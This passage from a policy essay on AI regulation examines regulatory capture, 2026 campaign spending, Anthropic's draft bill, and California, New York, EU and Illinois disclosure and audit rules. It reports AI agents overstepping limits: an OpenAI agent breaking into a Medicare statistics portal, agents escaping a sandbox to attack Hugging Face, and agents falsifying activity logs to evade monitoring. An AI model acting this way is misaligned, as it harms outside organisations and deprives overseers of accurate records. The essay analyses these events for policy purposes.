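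But somebody has to choose the group, and companies can capture it as well. Ayres and Braithwaite propose letting rival groups compete for its position, so that they can replace a group that has grown too friendly with the industry. They also recognise that an overzealous group could obstruct sensible agreements. With AI, some test results may need to stay secret because they could help someone build a weapon or steal a model. A group could receive such results only if its staff had security clearance, which would make it harder for rivals to take its place.

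### Three overseers instead of one

Additional overseers could reduce the risk from capture. Suppose each overseer has a 30 per cent chance of being captured, independently of the others, and any one of them can stop a dangerous model. Oversight then fails only if all of them are captured. Going from one overseer to three lowers the probability of that from 30 per cent to 2.7 per cent (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3).

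The benefit depends on the three being independent. If one company funds all three, or all three rely on the same experts, they may be captured together, and the probability that all three are captured goes back up to 0.3. Even partial dependence removes most of the benefit. Suppose a common influence captures all three with probability 0.2, and that otherwise each is captured independently with probability 0.125. Each still has a 0.3 chance of capture, but the chance that all three are captured is about 0.2.

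Extra vetoes also block more safe models. If each of three overseers wrongly blocks 10 per cent of safe models, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one blocks a given safe model is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent. Requiring two of the three to agree to block a model reduces these errors but gives up most of the protection against capture.

| Who can block a release | Dangerous model passes because of capture | Safe model wrongly blocked |
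|---|---|---|
| One overseer | 30% | 10% |
| Any one of three | 2.7% | 27.1% |
| Any two of three, acting together | 21.6% | 2.8% |

The table assumes that a captured overseer always lets a dangerous model pass and an honest one always stops it. The error rates are for overseers who are not captured. All the starting figures are invented, but the trade-off doesn't depend on the exact values.

Tripartism avoids part of the trade-off because it allows for many overseers without giving each a veto. One agency could hold the power to block a model, while several other bodies see the same evidence and can take the agency to court. Any of them can expose the agency if it is captured. A false alarm would at worst delay the model, because the court can dismiss the complaint. This arrangement protects people only as well as the court does.

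### What researchers have measured

Some of the best-known evidence on business influence comes from the US practice of publishing draft rules for comment. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, studied more than 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They recorded whether each commenter wanted more or less regulation, and compared the draft of each rule with the final version. Agencies tended to change rules in the direction businesses wanted, but not in the direction other commenters wanted. The effect was greater when businesses submitted a larger share of the comments.

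This shows influence, which is not quite capture. Businesses may have sent better evidence, and an agency that corrects a mistake after reading that evidence has done its job. But the public had the same formal right to comment and apparently got little from it. That right is much weaker than what Ayres and Braithwaite propose, because it doesn't give a group the regulator's information or the power to enforce the statute.

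Research on AI policy is more recent and less quantitative. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts about how the industry influenced AI policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, 13 advocacy, 10 the capture of academic research and nine the management of information. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that put too much weight on some goals. The interviews can't show how often any of this happened, and they predate the large election campaigns and most of the state laws of 2025 and 2026.

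Birhane and colleagues listed 27 mechanisms of regulatory capture and found 249 instances in 100 news articles, 75 of them from Reuters. Attempts to shape public debate and evasion of existing law were the most common. The most frequent justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape and that the national interest is at stake. Their definition is very broad because it counts evasion of the law as capture, and a company that breaks a privacy law has not thereby captured the agency that enforces it. They acknowledge that they do not measure how much capture occurs.

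*AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), a paper in the journal AI & Society, focuses on the danger that powerful firms will use safety rules to enrich themselves unjustly. It presents an argument rather than measurements, and it ends by criticizing several proposed remedies. Together, these studies make it reasonable to expect capture in AI regulation, but none provides a figure that could replace the 0.3 in the example.

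### Money and voters in the 2026 midterms

The United States has not had much of a federal AI regulator to capture, so companies and investors have focused on the politicians who might create one. Two networks of political groups spent heavily on the November 2026 midterm elections. Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation, spent at least $54 million. Its donors include Brockman and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First, which supports stricter rules, says it spent more than $63 million. An affiliated group, Public First Action, had raised $80 million earlier in the campaign, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

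In Galbraith's terms, this is closer to competition than to countervailing power, even though each side limits the other, because much of the money on both sides comes from AI companies and people who have made fortunes from them. Anthropic may well want what the public wants, but the public would have no power over it if it changed its position. Stigler's objection also applies, because the two sides could agree on a federal law that suits the whole industry.

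The election results are weak evidence of what the spending achieved. Of the 48 congressional candidates Leading the Future supported, 41 won, compared with ten of Public First's 17, but many of Leading the Future's candidates were running in safe seats. In the most expensive contest between the two groups, a Democratic primary in Manhattan, Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI law. Bores lost, although Public First spent $15 million supporting him. Leading the Future also spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now governor-elect of Florida, who then endorsed state AI rules that the group's donors oppose.

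Both networks largely stayed out of the general election, Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) reported in Politico's *Dems made Big Tech a foil*. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites a late-October calculation by The Intercept that only 5 per cent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Low turnout makes primaries cheaper to influence, and the networks also seem to have realised that voters had turned against AI.

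In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, cites polling in which four in five Americans, including almost 80 per cent of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. These majorities don't show support for any particular law, and Wiblin thinks AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth most important reason for the backlash at the polls. Stigler would expect this pattern, in which most people want rules but few vote on the issue, while a few companies care about every clause.

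The midterms still count against the most pessimistic version of his theory, because they suggest that enough angry people can overcome a well-organised industry for a while. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and many of them had campaigned against the technology industry. Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective told reporters that members of Congress would now fear voters on this issue more than they feared pro-AI spending.

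Turning that anger into law is harder. A federal bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. A group that wants no law has to win at only one of these stages. This favours opponents of regulation in the industry and gives some support to the experts who told Wei and colleagues they feared capture would produce no rules at all.

### The bill Anthropic drafted

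In October 2026, Politico revealed that Anthropic had privately given members of Congress a draft bill to regulate companies like itself. Developers would have to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and submit to outside evaluation, though they could pay the evaluators themselves. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's control. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that the Commerce Department would need an order from a federal judge, and that no other agency could halt a model on its own.

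Critics saw Anthropic as writing its own rules. Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objected to the bill's high threshold for government action and noted that Anthropic had spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz accused the company of fearing enforcement against itself more than the government's inability to enforce rules against everyone. He found the draft's enforcement weaker than that of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from earlier in the year.

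California already uses the same figures as Anthropic's threshold to define catastrophic risk, and a bipartisan draft in June did too. But using them to determine when the government may act is different from using them to determine which dangers a company must plan for. A model likely to kill 40 people would fall below the threshold, so the government could not act on that basis.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, was less hostile. He called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had offered, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act on rulemaking and emergency shutdowns. He added that limiting those two powers might make sense to someone who feared that a president would use them against a company he disliked. Anthropic had grounds for that fear, because the Trump administration had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly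 three weeks in June, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*. Requiring a judge's order protects the company, but it also fixes the grounds for a decision and lets someone contest it, which answers two of the four questions.

The same defence does not work for the part of the draft that would have overridden state laws on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. A president can't use a Californian reporting duty to punish a company. If anything, distrust of the federal government is a reason to keep the states involved. Anthropic supported California's law, SB 53, in September 2025 because Washington was too slow, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*. In June 2026 it said that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law". The draft fits that statement only if it counts as a strong law,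 which Mowshowitz denies.

In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz quotes a reply from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino said that congressional offices had wanted to see what the company's published proposals would look like as a bill. He promised to revise the section on state law and make clear that states would keep an important role, for example in setting standards for evaluators. His explanation is plausible, and it shows how capture can happen through drafting. A company can write the first version of its own regulation without anyone acting improperly, because legislators need text and the company has lawyers who understand the technology.

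What happened next supports Ayres and Braithwaite. Outsiders could read the draft only because somebody leaked it, but once they could, they found its weaknesses within days, and the company agreed to change some of them.

### Letting the industry regulate itself

In the summer of 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, instead proposed a self-regulatory body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the idea, but Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told President Trump that a national AI regulator was a mistake.

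A body of this kind could pay well enough to attract experts and would have inside knowledge of the industry. That would ease the shortage of information and staff that makes public agencies vulnerable to capture. But it would also give the industry much of the influence it would normally have to capture a regulator to get.

*Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) points out that FINRA enforces laws passed by Congress, and that a public agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it and approves its work. Even so, the advocacy group Better Markets sees little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately. An AI version without a public agency above it would be a single overseer, and unusually likely to be captured. A competent agency could check the industry body's technical work, but the United States would have to build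 that agency first.

### Whether the states remain overseers

Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, determines how many governments oversee frontier developers. California, New York and Illinois have their own laws. If Congress sets a minimum standard and lets states go further, companies answer to several governments, and states can still enforce their laws when federal enforcement is weak. If federal law replaces state law, companies only have to win over the federal government.

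In December 2025, a Trump administration executive order told the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states with AI laws it considered onerous. *America's AI Governance Crisis Is a Democracy Crisis* (MacCleery, 2026) describes how the White House asked Congress in March 2026 to override state AI laws without creating a new regulator. The proposal would have removed existing oversight and replaced it with almost nothing.

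A bipartisan draft from June, by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, offered more in return. It would have stopped states from regulating how companies build AI models, while letting them regulate how people use the models. Large developers would have had to hire licensed auditors every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Both the restriction on states and the audit requirement would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them, which would have limited the damage if the federal regulator were captured.

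Supporters of preemption have a democratic argument as well as a commercial one. A developer can't easily train a separate model for each state, so the strictest state may set the rules for the whole country, including for people who cannot vote there. Conflicting vetoes would also lead to more mistaken refusals, as in the example of the three overseers. This is a good reason for Congress to decide who may block a model, but a weaker reason to override state reporting duties, which require some paperwork but don't keep a model off the market.

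After the midterms, the law firm WilmerHale judged in *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) that Congress was unlikely to pass a broad preemption law. It cited Democratic opposition and a September letter in which 26 attorneys general from both parties asked Congress to protect state laws and let state officials enforce federal ones. Letting states enforce federal laws would add overseers without adding rules, since every state would apply the same standard.

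But states are not fully independent of one another. New York and Illinois modelled their laws on California's, so a gap in one may appear in all three, and the same companies lobby in each capital. Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law and later removed its central duties, including a ban on algorithmic discrimination. According to MacCleery, more than 150 industry lobbyists had worked to weaken the law.

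## Disclosure duties: what companies must tell the state and the public

The laws of California, New York and Illinois are mainly disclosure laws. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) first set out this approach, known as "trust but verify".

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer is Scott Singer, explains the reasoning behind disclosure laws. Lawmakers who act early may lock in bad rules, but waiting leaves the public exposed. Disclosure laws are meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Because companies know the most about the technology, they design and publish their own safety practices, and government bodies check their claims.

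### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only to large frontier developers, defined as those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework describes how the company decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, which safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification for the change.

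The developer must also publish a report on each new model by the day of its release. The report summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Smaller frontier developers need only publish basic facts, such as the model's intended uses.

Models can be dangerous before release, so a large developer also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use. These summaries are due every three months, unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule, and the public does not see them.

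Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. There are four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
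- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

The threshold for catastrophic risk is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, the same figures as in Anthropic's draft bill. If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

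Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must review them and may pass them to the governor, the legislature or the federal government. From January 1, 2027, the office must also send the governor and legislature an annual summary that doesn't name the companies.

SB 53 also protects whistleblowers. A developer may not punish employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. If one of these employees sues and shows that her disclosure contributed to a punishment such as dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously within the company. Other employees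 have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, and SB 53 does not protect anyone for going to the press.

A large developer that breaks the rules on publication, reporting or false statements, or fails to follow its own framework, faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue to collect it. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue, so one fine would not deter much, and the risk of a public lawsuit probably matters more.

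### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it closer to SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely*, the two laws require the same frameworks and model reports and define catastrophic risk the same way.

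New York gives developers only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. But according to the governor's memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the 72 hours begin when the developer determines that such an incident has occurred. The deadline may therefore not apply yet to a company that is still investigating.

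New York's oversight is also better equipped. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the law, and the department can write detailed rules. Large developers must file a statement with the department and share the cost of this work, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. But the final version omits whistleblower protections and outside audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Private citizens also cannot sue under it, according to IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry.

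The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine their providers since August 2, 2026. The strictest duties apply to providers of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, falls into this category. Providers of these models must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the Commission's AI Office. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict a model, which gives it power over a company's decisions as well as its disclosures.

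A voluntary code of practice, signed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among others, sets out these duties in more detail. Signatories send the AI Office their safety frameworks and a report on each model. They need only publish summaries, and only where these help to assess or reduce systemic risk. Deadlines for reporting incidents range from two days, when a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, to 15 days for harms such as serious injury. The deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach is five days. European law also protects whistleblowers who report violations of the Act and, in some circumstances, those who go to the press after official channels have failed.

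California and New York therefore require companies to tell the public more than the European Union does, though European officials receive more information than American ones. The difference matters to the argument that regulation is a democratic check, because voters can't act on information they don't have.

### What changes when a company has to disclose

These duties all leave the decision to release a model with the company. Under SB 53, a company could publish an assessment that its new model poses a serious risk and release the model the same day, as long as its own framework allowed this. So disclosure alone doesn't make premise 3 true.

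Disclosure lets other people act. A hospital that reads a worrying test result can object in public or buy from another company. An employee can resign, as an Anthropic researcher did in September 2026 over the company's safety risks. An attorney general can compare a company's statements with its conduct and sue, and a legislature can write a stricter law. In terms of the four questions, the company still makes the decision, but more people can contest it and abuse carries greater consequences.

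These responses require an institution that is willing and able to act. They also take time, and a company may release a model on the same day it publishes the report describing it.

### The Medicare breach, by date

One of OpenAI's accidents in 2026 shows how much depends on the wording of a reporting duty. On June 18, an internal OpenAI agent without the safeguards of a public model was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute, then broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, and retrieved public and non-public files. Documents released by the Australian government, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* arranges by date, show what followed. (It was already June 19 in Australia.)

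By August 12, OpenAI's security team had reviewed billions of past agent runs and recorded the breach internally. On September 10, 29 days later and twelve weeks after the breach, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or personal information.

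OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on October 6, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). He said the company had wanted to establish more of the facts before speaking to those affected. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed Australia might not have discovered the breach if OpenAI hadn't sent the email.

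The table shows when each rule would have required a report if it had applied to the breach. It assumes that OpenAI learned of the breach on August 12 and recognised at once what had happened, although the company may have known earlier.

| Rule | Time allowed | Latest date for a report | Would the breach have met the definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, imminent danger to life | 24 hours | August 13 | No |
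| RAISE Act | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred | August 15 | Probably not |
| EU code, serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | August 17 | Doubtful |
| SB 53, other critical safety incidents | 15 days | August 27 | Almost certainly not |

OpenAI missed all four dates, but probably none of these rules would have required a report. The breach did not kill or injure anyone, it caused far less than $1 billion in damage, and nobody stole the model's weights. The deception category doesn't obviously fit either, because breaking into an outside portal is different from deceiving OpenAI. New York's amendments follow California's law closely, so the result there would probably be the same.

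It is less certain whether European law requires the incident to be reported. The AI Act counts an incident as serious if it causes death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. Reading some non-public statistics doesn't fit easily into any of these categories, although the code's five-day limit shows that its drafters expected some cyberattacks to qualify. The Act also exempts models used only for research and development before they reach the market, and this agent ran on an unreleased model.

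Even if the breach had qualified in California, the developer would have reported it to the Office of Emergency Services in Sacramento. SB 53 doesn't require a developer to tell the victim or a foreign government. The office could have passed the report to federal officials, who might have told the Australians, but the law didn't require anyone to do so. Australians, like the resident of Lagos, depend on a foreign agency's goodwill unless their own government passes a disclosure law.

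Australia's government is now considering mandatory reporting of cyber incidents involving AI, and Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI would support it. OpenAI also now monitors training runs in real time, and it told the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Australian voters therefore gained some influence over an American company, but only because the company had voluntarily sent an email. The inquiry was also limited, since OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear.

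### California's first year

The July attack on Hugging Face was more serious, but in the state's view the reporting duty did not apply to it either. An official from the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. The office later said that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

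KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running at the time. That is debatable, because the exclusion covers evaluations designed to make a model deceive its developer, whereas OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Outside investigators also found that the agents had falsified parts of their activity logs, which looks like deception to avoid monitoring. It is harder to determine whether this showed "materially increased catastrophic risk", a phrase the statute doesn't explain. The company is the first to interpret that phrase in each case, when it decides whether to report.

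The public learned of the attack because Hugging Face detected and announced it, and OpenAI then admitted its part. OpenAI later let in outside investigators, who agreed to examine only an 18-day period and not to study how well the company had investigated and fixed its failures. California's law produced none of this information.

There is little evidence yet of how well companies comply. The first annual summary of incidents isn't due until January 1, 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". A lack of incident reports could mean that companies are hiding incidents or that hardly any meet the definition, and the public cannot tell which.

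Enforcement has so far relied mostly on other laws. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September and sued OpenAI on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws in its caption. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its experiments were under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones.

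No court has tested these claims. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appears to single the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). Still, the case illustrates that once a company has publicly described its safeguards, officials can hold it to that description. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith.

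OpenAI has asked California to strengthen its AI safety law. On August 22, it proposed that the state require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados tras el incidente* (2026) and Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The Medicare breach fits that description fairly well. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach at least ten days earlier, and another 19 days passed before the company told Australia.

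The proposal addresses a gap, because a reporting deadline that starts at discovery gives a company no reason to look for incidents, and a careless company may discover fewer than a careful one. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because it reviewed old runs after the Hugging Face attack. But a duty to monitor doesn't require a company to report what it finds, so covering cases like Medicare would also take a broader definition of an incident and a duty to tell the victim.

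### Companies that write their own standards

Under SB 53, a company can be fined for failing to follow its framework, but the company writes that framework itself. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee wrote in its analysis that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures. The law may therefore encourage companies to be vague, because it is harder to prove that a company broke a promise to take "appropriate measures" than that it broke a precise one.

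Under SB 53, a company can also lower its standards without an official's approval. If it drops a pledge, as Anthropic did in February, it must publish the new framework and its reasons within 30 days. On Lovett's account of arbitrary power, this is a small improvement on a voluntary policy, because an effective rule binds the company until it changes its framework. Pettit would object that the people at risk still don't control the rule.

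Defenders of the law can reply that officials in 2025 didn't know enough to write good standards, and that a bad standard can be worse than none. A company that has to satisfy an outdated test may neglect a danger the test misses. Published frameworks also let outsiders compare companies and notice when one framework is vaguer than the others. This is a good argument for beginning with disclosure, but it gets weaker each year because the law is supposed to produce the knowledge needed for stricter rules. *Trust but Verify* itself calls SB 53 a first step and leaves open how detailed the frameworks should be.

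### Redaction and officials who cannot use what they receive

Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Some secrecy is necessary, because a detailed account of how a model helped design a pathogen could be dangerous. But the company first decides what to redact, and "trade secrets" can cover much of what a critic would want to know. SB 53 does not automatically give officials the unredacted version.

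A subpoena should solve that problem, though Bonta's complaint suggests that it may not do so quickly. *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that the complaint accuses OpenAI of answering with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If that is accurate, even an official with legal powers to investigate has struggled to learn what happened. A lawsuit can compel the release of more documents, but it takes years.

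SB 53 also gives no role to the kind of public-interest group that Ayres and Braithwaite proposed. Such a group could check whether a redaction hides a failure instead of protecting a secret. Only the company and a few officials see the incident reports and internal risk summaries.

Officials may also fail to use the information they have. In the Medicare case, nobody at Services Australia noticed OpenAI's email for almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed the vulnerability five days after the email arrived, took the portal offline that evening and rated the incident's impact as "low". The agency took nine days to inform the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute, so a 72-hour deadline for the company would have been of limited use.

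According to the same documents, while Australian officials were deciding what to do, the head of information security at Services Australia planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement. He may have wanted to fix the portal before other hackers heard of it. But officials can be as keen as a company to control when bad news comes out, so a report to the state is a poor substitute for a report to the public. Premise 4, that public institutions are more answerable than companies, is less plausible when voters cannot see what those institutions know.

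California's Office of Emergency Services mostly deals with disasters such as fires and earthquakes. It must review incident reports, but SB 53 gives it no power to order a developer to change anything. It has begun to acquire expertise. Michael Chen, who co-wrote *Trust but Verify*, now works there. But two other contributors went to companies the law covers. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a co-author, is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser, is at OpenAI. Companies can usually pay more than a state agency, though such moves don't show that anyone has been corrupted. New York plans to fund its office by charging developers, which should ease the shortage of money but may not ease the competition for staff.

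### Free speech

American disclosure laws also face a constitutional risk, because the First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them. Under a 1985 Supreme Court decision, *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*, the government can fairly easily require businesses to give purely factual and uncontroversial information about what they sell. Courts are stricter when a law compels opinions on contested subjects. In 2024 a federal appeals court sided with the social media company X against a California law that made platforms report whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation.

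An AI company could argue that catastrophic risk is also contested. Some researchers think such risks are negligible, and the company might not want to publish thresholds for dangers it doesn't believe in. This is a serious argument against the public framework, which has to describe the company's approach to those dangers. It is weaker against the duty to disclose when a model came out or whether outside evaluators tested it, since these are facts.

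California can reply that SB 53 requires companies to describe their own practices and leaves them free to say they consider the risk small. Incident reports are even easier to defend, because they record events and go to officials confidentially. Airlines and drug companies have long filed similar reports on accidents and side effects.

A company could therefore win only part of a case. Under SB 53, if a court strikes down one part of the law, the rest stays in force, so the state could lose the public frameworks and keep the confidential reports. Officials would still receive warnings about dangerous models, but the public would have much less information for judging how those officials respond.

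## Independent audits: who checks a company's safety claims

A company's published safety framework describes what the company says it does. Checking whether the company does it requires access to internal records, which an independent auditor can examine. California and New York don't require large frontier developers to hire an auditor, but Illinois will starting in 2028.

### How an audit works in Illinois

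Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws on AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Governing (2026) reported that AI companies backed the bill, which passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5. It covers the same developers as California's SB 53 and imposes similar disclosure duties. It adds a yearly audit of every large frontier developer, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets out how the audit must work.

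The developer chooses and pays the auditor, and no official has to approve the choice. The developer and auditor must not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee must not depend on the findings. The auditor must have experience working with experts on the safety of frontier models.

The company must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the Act. It may require auditors to read sensitive documents on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking.

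The auditor then compares the company's conduct with the section of the Act on safety frameworks and reports. Because that section requires a developer to follow its own framework, much of the audit checks whether the company kept its own promises. Suppose a company promises in its framework to test each model's hacking skills before using it widely inside the company. The auditor could ask when staff tested each model and when they began using it, and might discover that one model was in use nine days before its test, which nobody could have learned from the framework alone. But if the company had promised only a superficial test, it would pass by running that test on time.

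The auditor's report covers whether the company has "substantially complied", any material departures from the rules, and the quality of internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving it, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. If those officials ask to see the report, the company may still redact trade secrets and other sensitive material.

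The Act sets no penalty for a bad report alone, but the attorney general can sue over a failure the report reveals, such as a broken promise in the framework, or over a missing audit. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Act also doesn't require an audit before release, so a dangerous model could be on the market for most of a year before an auditor examined how the company had tested it.

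In its client guide *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the law firm Cooley expects these audits to involve more, including proof that safeguards are effective. The Act doesn't clearly require this. An ambitious auditor could use the assessment of internal controls to ask harder questions, but a company that disliked them could hire a different auditor the following year.

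### California's rules for auditors

In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, that create a framework for outside evaluation of AI, CIO Dive reported. The bills regulate auditors but do not require developers to have an audit.

SB 813 creates an official status, "independent verification organization," for auditors with proven expertise in AI risk. According to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must decide by January 1, 2028 who qualifies, and when to suspend or withdraw the status. These organizations may charge market rates to the companies they assess, as long as payment doesn't depend on the result. They must report every year to the agency and the legislature on their methods and any relevant changes in their funding, but they don't have to report what they found.

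AB 1405 sets up a public register of auditors. From January 1, 2029, anyone who sells or conducts an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state law must be registered, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors may not evaluate their own work or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit as an employee of the company in the previous 12 months. Their reports must state what they could not examine. Anyone can report an auditor for misconduct, and the state can remove the auditor from the register after giving it a chance to respond. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules instead.

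The legislature weakened one of these safeguards. Earlier versions of AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after an audit. The final version bars individual auditors from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit. An auditor who hopes for a job offer the month after an audit therefore has a reason to be lenient. The auditor gives the report to the company, and neither law requires the company to show it to anyone else.

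Illinois requires audits but hardly regulates the auditors. A developer could hire an organization approved under California's auditor regulations for its Illinois audit, but no law obliges it to, and California does not itself require audits.

### Evaluators inside the company

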